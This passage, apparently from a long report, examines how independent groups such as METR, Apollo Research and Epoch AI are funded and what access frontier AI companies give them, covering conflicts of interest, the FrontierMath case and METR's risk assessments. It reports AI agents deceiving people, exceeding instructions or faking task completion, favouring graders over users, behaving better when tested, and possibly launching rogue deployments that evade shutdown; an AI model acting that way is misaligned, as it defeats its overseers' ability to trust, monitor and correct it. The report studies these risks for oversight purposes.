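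Resolution also hopes to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which would show that, under certain assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low as training time and data grow. The team does not expect to prove this for neural networks, the kind of system that companies build. It plans to prove results for simplified systems and then try to bring real training closer to them. Developers could use such a theorem as a guide, but not to certify a particular model.

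The founders considered joining a company, which would have given them access to its models and knowledge of how it trains them. They chose independence partly because they might find only reasons to think alignment is very hard, and speaking out about that is easier from outside a company.

Neither Resolution nor RESI is fully independent of the companies, since both plan to use frontier models in their research. Models can now do original mathematics, so this plan is reasonable, but it is expensive. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from highly automated research, and is preparing to raise at least ten times its first target if the early work succeeds. Much of that money could go to the frontier companies as payment for their models. Resolution also thinks companies may keep their best models off the market and share them only with organisations that have strong security, which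 is one of its reasons for wanting to be large.

A theorist who uses a company's model to work on proofs depends on that company less than an outside evaluator does. If OpenAI closes the theorist's account, the theorist can continue the proof with a competitor's model or an open-weight one, but an evaluator who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model is dangerous needs access to that model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

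How well an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends partly on how far behind it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

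Other estimates put the gap at four months or more. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on the benchmarks with private questions.

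| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | A combined benchmark score | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | An index of overall capability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

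The private benchmarks may be more accurate, because developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen. All the estimates also leave out unreleased models, so, as Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Even a lag of several months matters little for many questions. A researcher with the weights can record a model's internal activity, alter it and watch what changes. They can also remove the safeguards, or train the model on bad data to see whether it becomes deceptive. Other groups can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later, which they cannot do with a product that a company updates or withdraws. The largest models need expensive hardware, however. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the parameters alone would take up more than a terabyte of memory.

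Researchers can learn much less from weights about how a model came to behave as it does. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from fully open models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, whose developers also publish the data and code. Researchers can trace a fully open model's behaviour back through training, but these models are generally weaker than the best open-weight ones.

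A company's unreleased models, training records and internal use remain closed to outsiders. Someone with a copy of Kimi could build a simulation resembling the Hugging Face incident and study how groups of agents behave in it, but they could not learn what OpenAI's agents had done or what warning signs had appeared during training.

The supply of new open-weight models also depends on companies and governments. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against one. A ban could not erase existing copies, but they would quickly fall behind closed models. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can already complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If open releases stopped and that trend continued, closed models would be able to complete tasks about eight times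 as long as existing open models can after a year.

### How companies might adopt outside results

Resolution acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how deep learning works at frontier scale. Irving's plan is to identify an obstacle and show, by proof or small experiment, that one training method fails because of it and another does not. A company would then try the better method on its models. He accepts that much of a company's system is invisible to outsiders, so its staff would have to do the final testing and tuning.

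RESI expects ideas to spread through people, so it plans to stay connected to the frontier companies by hosting regular visitors and speakers. It also thinks companies will have a commercial reason to listen. Safety concerns already delay some releases, so a method that gives more assurance without making a model less useful could save a company time and money.

Outside research has spread this way before. Redwood Research developed much of AI control, the safeguards for models whose alignment has failed. Irving lists control among the methods frontier companies now rely on. But control was easy to adopt because a company can add it to the models it already has.

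Scientist AI would place a greater burden on a company. Companies earn money from agents, so they are unlikely to replace them with a system that only answers questions. They might add such a system as a guard, but a guard as large as the agent could roughly double the computing cost of each task, and a competitor without one could charge less. A law requiring every company to use such a guard would remove that advantage, though only in the countries that passed it.

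Customers could also install the guard themselves. A hospital or government department that uses an AI agent can usually see what the agent is about to do on its systems, and can send each proposed action to a separate guard for checking first. Canada and Germany could require this for the agents they buy, which would let LawZero use its research without a frontier company's agreement.

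## Whether an assessor should take the companies' money

An outside assessor needs a frontier company's consent to test an unreleased model, and someone has to pay for the test. The two best-known independent assessors, METR and Apollo Research, have opposite policies on whether the company should pay.

### The two policies

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. It tries to remove conflicts of interest and promises to disclose the rest in each assessment. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

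METR was once open to gifts from individual company employees other than senior decision-makers, though it wanted such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. Beth Barnes described this policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising appeal from the year after the Audacious Project grant. METR has since stopped accepting gifts from company employees.

Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents this as the right policy until the field matures and other ways of paying look promising. It adds four rules:

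- Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an assessor on a fixed fee still hopes for the next contract. None of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one client. This could easily become a problem because there are so few frontier companies. If Apollo's fee income came equally from five of them, each would supply a fifth of it.

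The third rule covers Apollo's staff but not its shareholders, who might also own part of a company that Apollo evaluates. Apollo published only some details of its conflict policy, so other rules may cover shareholders.

### What each organisation lives on

METR is a charity, so it has to file a public tax return. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, it had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7 per cent of it from contributions and none from fees for its services. It spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that rate.

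METR's finances have improved much since then. Its share of the Audacious Project money, about $17 million, would have covered two years of spending at the 2024 level. In August 2026 it reported roughly $71 million in commitments, more than five times its 2024 revenue, although donors may pay this out over several years. METR plans to spend the money on projects including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of companies' monitoring systems.

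The donors METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The individual donors include Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston and Steve Newman. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the rest of the field, is not on the list.

Apollo began with philanthropic money, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. As a public benefit corporation it can also take investment, and the venture capital firm 50Y led its first round, which was oversubscribed. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and research. When Apollo announced the round, it did not say how much it had raised or how much it earned from evaluations.

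A private American company does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot work out how much Apollo depends on its largest client. By contrast, anyone can check that METR earned no fees in 2024. Apollo could solve this by publishing the figure. Fees need not be secret, and many charities report theirs.

### The arguments for fees and for donations

The best argument for fees is that the companies create the need for assessment and can easily afford to pay for it. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of METR's 2024 budget about every hour and a half, on average. If donors pay for assessments instead, they subsidise some of the richest companies in the world with money that could have gone to research nobody else will fund. For the same reason, Epoch AI, which does some paid work for AI companies, tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants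 do.

Income from fees also grows with demand. Apollo said that the market for its evaluations was growing quickly and that it would struggle to keep up as a nonprofit. A donor may lose interest, whereas a company that needs an assessment for every new model has a reason to keep paying.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, which many people concerned about extinction treat as their main project, has ended up helping the companies. If so, free evaluations are an especially poor use of donors' money. But charging would not answer this objection, because the companies would still get whatever benefit they now receive from having an outsider test their models.

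An assessor that lives on fees may lose both its access and its income if a client leaves after a bad report. METR, which is funded by donations, would lose only the access and could still pay its staff. Donations also let it work on questions that no company would pay anyone to investigate. METR's *Why donate?* credits donations for results including a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to commission that trial.

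Donors can also bias an assessor. People who give to METR because they fear AI may be more generous after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. METR's trial of programmers is mild evidence against such a bias, since it made AI look less powerful than its users believed, but it is only one study.

METR has also shown that an assessor can go easy on companies without taking their money. It relies on donations instead of company fees, but it could still lose access to the companies' systems. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might have made some of the same cuts anyway, but METR listed these choices as effects of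 its need for good relations with the companies.

### Free tokens

The companies METR assesses support it in kind by giving it free tokens. The practice goes back to METR's early days, when companies gave it computing credits and some non-public access for informal tests, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Barnes listed free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives" and said several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

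Whether free tokens amount to funding depends on what METR uses them for. A company that asks METR to test an unreleased model has to let METR run it, so that access is not a donation. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy these tokens, so they save it money just as a cash grant for computing would.

METR calls the quantity "significant" but does not give its dollar value. Its tax return probably would not show the value either, because American charities leave donated services out of the revenue they report there. If each of METR's 25 technical staff used $500 worth of tokens a day for 250 days a year, the total would be about $3.1 million, or more than a third of METR's total spending in 2024. The $500 is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

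METR could now afford to pay the list price for its everyday use of public models and accept free tokens only for assessments. It would have to give up some research, but it would be easier to defend the claim that METR takes no company money, because a company could no longer raise METR's everyday costs by withdrawing free tokens. If METR keeps the free tokens, it could publish the value of each company's tokens at list price.

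### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI shows that a funder can cause trouble without asking anyone to change a result. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in any model's training data. The best models then solved about 2 per cent of them.

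On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

Most people learned the rest in January 2025 from *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post by an Epoch contractor. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of them had believed only Epoch would use their work. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email.

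Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors had no access to them.

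Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed the contract with OpenAI for the late disclosure. Epoch later accepted more of the blame. It said that the contract did require OpenAI's permission before any public announcement, and that it had asked for this before the launch in November, but that nothing had stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It had told only some of them, and had not named the company.

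Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers of the post pointed out that this left a gap, because a company can test many versions of a model on a benchmark, keep the version that scores best and repeat the process without training on the problems. The benchmark still helps the company build a more capable model, which some of the mathematicians might not have wanted.

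Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant for this test. They are enough to expose a large exaggeration but not a small one, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would typically score between 13 and 37 per cent on a random set of 50.

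OpenAI obtained these terms without being Epoch's main funder. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch had received more than $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. A rule that only limited each company's share of an assessor's income might have allowed the arrangement.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to announce both publicly. It still works for the companies, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists recent projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI in 2026. Before accepting a partner, Epoch now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, paid for the pilot of a successor called FrontierMath: Open Problems, and OpenAI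 funded work on the software that checks the answers.

The list of projects does not include prices, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch also says it invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly. Apollo's recusal rule can keep an employee who owns shares off a project, but it would not help when the organisation itself owns them.

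### Auditors and rating agencies

Other industries have much more experience with assessors who depend on the companies they assess. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

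The next year, Congress created a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the American financial regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

The restriction on other services is relevant to Apollo, which wants to sell its monitoring tools first to companies that lead in building or using AI agents. Some of those companies could also be its evaluation clients. Apollo's second rule bars grants and investments from them but does not mention sales. If a frontier company bought both evaluations and monitoring tools, Apollo, like Andersen, would risk losing more than the evaluation fee by giving a harsh evaluation. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers, which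 should help a little.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that charged borrowers and another that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The ratings team dealt with business, and the other team monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate about complex bundles of debt, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

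These studies suggest that dependence on clients affects judgement, but they cannot fully separate the effect of payment from other differences between the agencies or teams. An experiment can isolate the effect of payment much better.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment, carried out with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system the researchers studied, each plant hired a private firm to visit three times a year and measure its emissions.

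Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

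- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers also took surprise readings at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

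Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was probably due to the incentives rather than to better auditors.

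The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment does not show that assessors should work without pay from industry. It also does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the second-year accuracy bonus had its own effect. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

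It is harder to reward accuracy or catch a biased report in AI than in air pollution. Engineers can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but assessors disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developers. The Gujarat plants also had to be audited, whereas METR's pilot depended on volunteers. However, METR and Apollo have public reputations to protect and much more to lose than an obscure firm selling $200 audits, so it would be unfair to expect anything like 29 per cent of their findings to be false.

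The experiment still exposes a weakness in both policies. A polluting plant had power over its auditor in two ways, because it paid the fee and could choose someone else the next year. METR has given up the fee, but a company can still decline to work with it again. Apollo is exposed to both kinds of power. Strict rules on paper, including compulsory rotation, had also failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

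### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the frontier companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in 2025, roughly what the largest American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would move assessors to a different company after a set period.

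Their model is the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Its successors now test cars and medical devices. An inspector can take industry money and remain credible if no single company controls its income.

The table compares the fund with the other arrangements.

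| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Can a company refuse an unwelcome assessor? | Check by a second party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes | Little in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | No | A random fifth of readings |
| Apollo Research | The company and Apollo | The company | Yes | None required |
| METR | The company and METR | Donors | Yes | None required |
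| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | The companies jointly | Only by leaving the scheme | Proposed, without details |

A fund of this kind would let the companies pay for assessments without each hiring its own assessor. But a company that disliked the fund's choice could stop contributing or refuse access, unless the law required it to take part. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, should start the fund and provide the initial money. That would be quick, but it would also let the companies write the first rules. A regulator could run the same scheme with compulsory fees, though it would need enough technical knowledge to choose good assessors.

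### Dependence on a few donors

Relying on philanthropy can create the same problem as relying on a single large client. Epoch lists its larger donations, and those with published amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly $47.8 million of that, or 96 per cent, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The training programme MATS depends on Coefficient to about the same degree.

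Even groups with several donors often share them. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organisation's main supporters. All three have also backed Epoch. Schmidt Sciences gives to METR and gave LawZero early support, and METR has received money on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation.

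Coefficient has no model to protect, so its grants do not create the same conflict as a fee from OpenAI. But one foundation's opinions about AI could become the opinions of the field, and a researcher who thinks Coefficient has the wrong priorities may find few other places to apply. METR's list of donors is reassuring because it includes foundations with broad interests, such as Pew and Packard, and shows that an assessor can raise large sums from outside the field's usual funders.

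Some of the donors have also invested in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient's money, Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn is the largest backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They may since have sold or given away some of their shares, and all three were already wealthy when they invested. They are very unlikely to be supporting safety research to raise Anthropic's share price, but an assessor that takes their money and reports on Anthropic should tell its readers about the connection.

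The link to AI companies will probably become stronger as employees sell their shares and start giving money away. METR's ban covers the most direct case, gifts from current employees, but as METR states it, the ban does not mention investors or former employees. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from many people. An employee might give to such a fund without directing the money to METR, and METR might never know. METR's full conflict policy may be stricter than the short version on its donation page.

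Taking money from foundations connected to companies raises a harder problem. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation will support technical work on "AI resilience", which means increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. One per cent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $1.3 billion in October 2025, about 18 times what METR raised in its record six months.

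An assessor of OpenAI should treat a grant from the foundation as company money, because the foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price and the two boards largely overlap. Groups that never assess OpenAI have less reason to refuse such a grant. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, for which the UK AI Security Institute chooses the recipients, is a better model for assessors too, provided the intermediary does not depend on OpenAI to survive.

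### What disclosure can cure

Disclosure would have prevented much of the damage in the FrontierMath case. A mathematician who did not want to help OpenAI could have turned down the work, and readers would have known that OpenAI owned the benchmark used to test o3. AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends public registers of such conflicts.

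A disclosure has to include amounts to be useful. A reader who knows only that METR uses "significant" free tokens, or that Apollo's clients pay a fair rate, cannot tell whether the assessor could afford to lose those tokens or clients. A reader could mostly judge this if the assessor disclosed the share of its income that comes from its largest client and the list price of any free services.

But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. In Gujarat, everybody knew who paid the auditors. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator therefore gave most reports only a cursory review, so an honest report was worth no more than a false one.

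*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends changing what assessors stand to gain by restricting the other services they can sell to the companies they audit, and by requiring a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it has audited. These rules would be a burden in such a small field. The paper notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. An assessor with a few dozen staff may have to exclude the people who understand a company best from auditing it.

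Repeating some of the work would require fewer sacrifices. A second team, chosen and paid by someone else, could rerun a random selection of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model. METR and Apollo could agree to check each other this way if the companies consented to their sharing access. Because METR relies on donations and Apollo charges fees, a consistent gap between their results would also be some evidence of how much the source of funding matters.

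## What access outsiders get, on what terms, and what it has shown

Each frontier AI company decides for itself how much access to give outsiders, which can range from using the products it sells to working in its offices.

### Six levels of access

The table lists levels of access from least to most. Each row gives a question that an outsider could not settle with only the access in the rows above.

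| Access | What the outsider gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model with its safeguards | How long a task can the model complete for an ordinary customer? |
| Early or less restricted versions | An unreleased model, or one that refuses less | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Visible reasoning | The text a model writes while working out an answer | Did the model suspect a test or plan to mislead? |
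| Training checkpoints | Copies of the model from several stages of training | Did training strengthen the behaviour? |
| Internal documents | Unredacted reports, staff surveys, usage data | Does the company's evidence support its public claims? |
| A desk inside the company | Internal tools and daily contact with staff | Do the safeguards work in practice as the documents describe? |

Outsiders can measure a good deal using public products. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and found that these skills were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The team works at METR, but any group with enough money could run similar tests. However, a public model may refuse a dangerous request, and a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability.

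Testing a less restricted version of a model avoids refusals, but outside testers also need the version that will be released. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release. In an account that METR quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers could not train the model further and never had the released version. That version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, so the tests could have missed abilities that the public later got.

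According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before launch.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads it may find that the model recognised it was being tested, or got the right answer by cheating. But the text is good evidence only if the company has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and an outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether it has.

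*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches a model to please whoever grades its work. The researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. These came from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3 model earned rewards for good results and received no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader.

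A test of the finished model could have shown that it favoured the grader, but not that this tendency had grown during training. Developers need to know about that growth because it suggests changing the training instead of adding another filter afterwards. The study covers one run of a model that was more than a year old, so it is better evidence about what this kind of training can do than about any current product.

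Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, the highest level. Apollo argues that a model could do serious harm while a company is still using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can measure. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Employee-level access would let an evaluator examine internal use and procedures directly. It would help less with models that recognise tests, since the companies' own researchers have the same problem.

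### The first Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) combined several of these levels. In February and March, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any person's knowledge or permission.

The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, published by backlist, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no control over METR's conclusions. The law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is more than 300 pages long.

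METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. On work that is cheap to check, such as rebuilding an existing program, agents completed projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent.
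- **Motive.** METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

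METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depended on access. METR learned from the companies that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which METR had to take on trust. A tester with only the public products would have had to guess at both.

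Because METR chose not to invite comparisons between the companies, readers learn that monitoring varied in quality but cannot easily tell which company had the weak monitoring. A customer or regulator would want to know. METR also offered companies a "silent exit", so nobody outside can tell whether a company began the exercise and left.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in the systems those companies use to monitor their agents, as METR has reported.

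### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has argued in reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it has let METR review several of these reports. METR sees passages that Anthropic removes from the public version and can comment on whether the cuts are reasonable.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | The model might act on bad aims without revealing them in its reasoning |
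| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model might behave well because it recognised the tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research, Anthropic's February report | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| November 2026 | Automated research, Anthropic's August report | Agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

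For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned training that might make a model's chain of thought misleading. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

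METR's draft contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms. After both sides revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor ones remained. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed only one interview before publication. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models.

Private answers sometimes raised new doubts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that staff had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. This removed much of METR's concern. Anthropic also admitted flaws in an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, which meant the model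 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR then worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR (2026) was harsher in its review that May. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

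METR had made a similar point in March, when it found it reassuring that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence comes too late to help decide whether to release a model, and it is never available for a model that the company does not release.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all four reviews, but its criticism in May makes it less likely that it did so out of politeness. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further, suggesting that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

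### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November review was part of a much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

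METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

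The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but was very unsure.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

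In the 2025 pilot, the cuts were small and METR thought they were justified. A year later, METR had seen far more, but much of what it had learned could not be published. Details of how a company trains its models may be the best evidence of its progress but also the most useful information for its rivals, so deeper access can easily leave the public with less to check.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so a second assessor with the same access would be especially useful here.

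### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had to be much quicker. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

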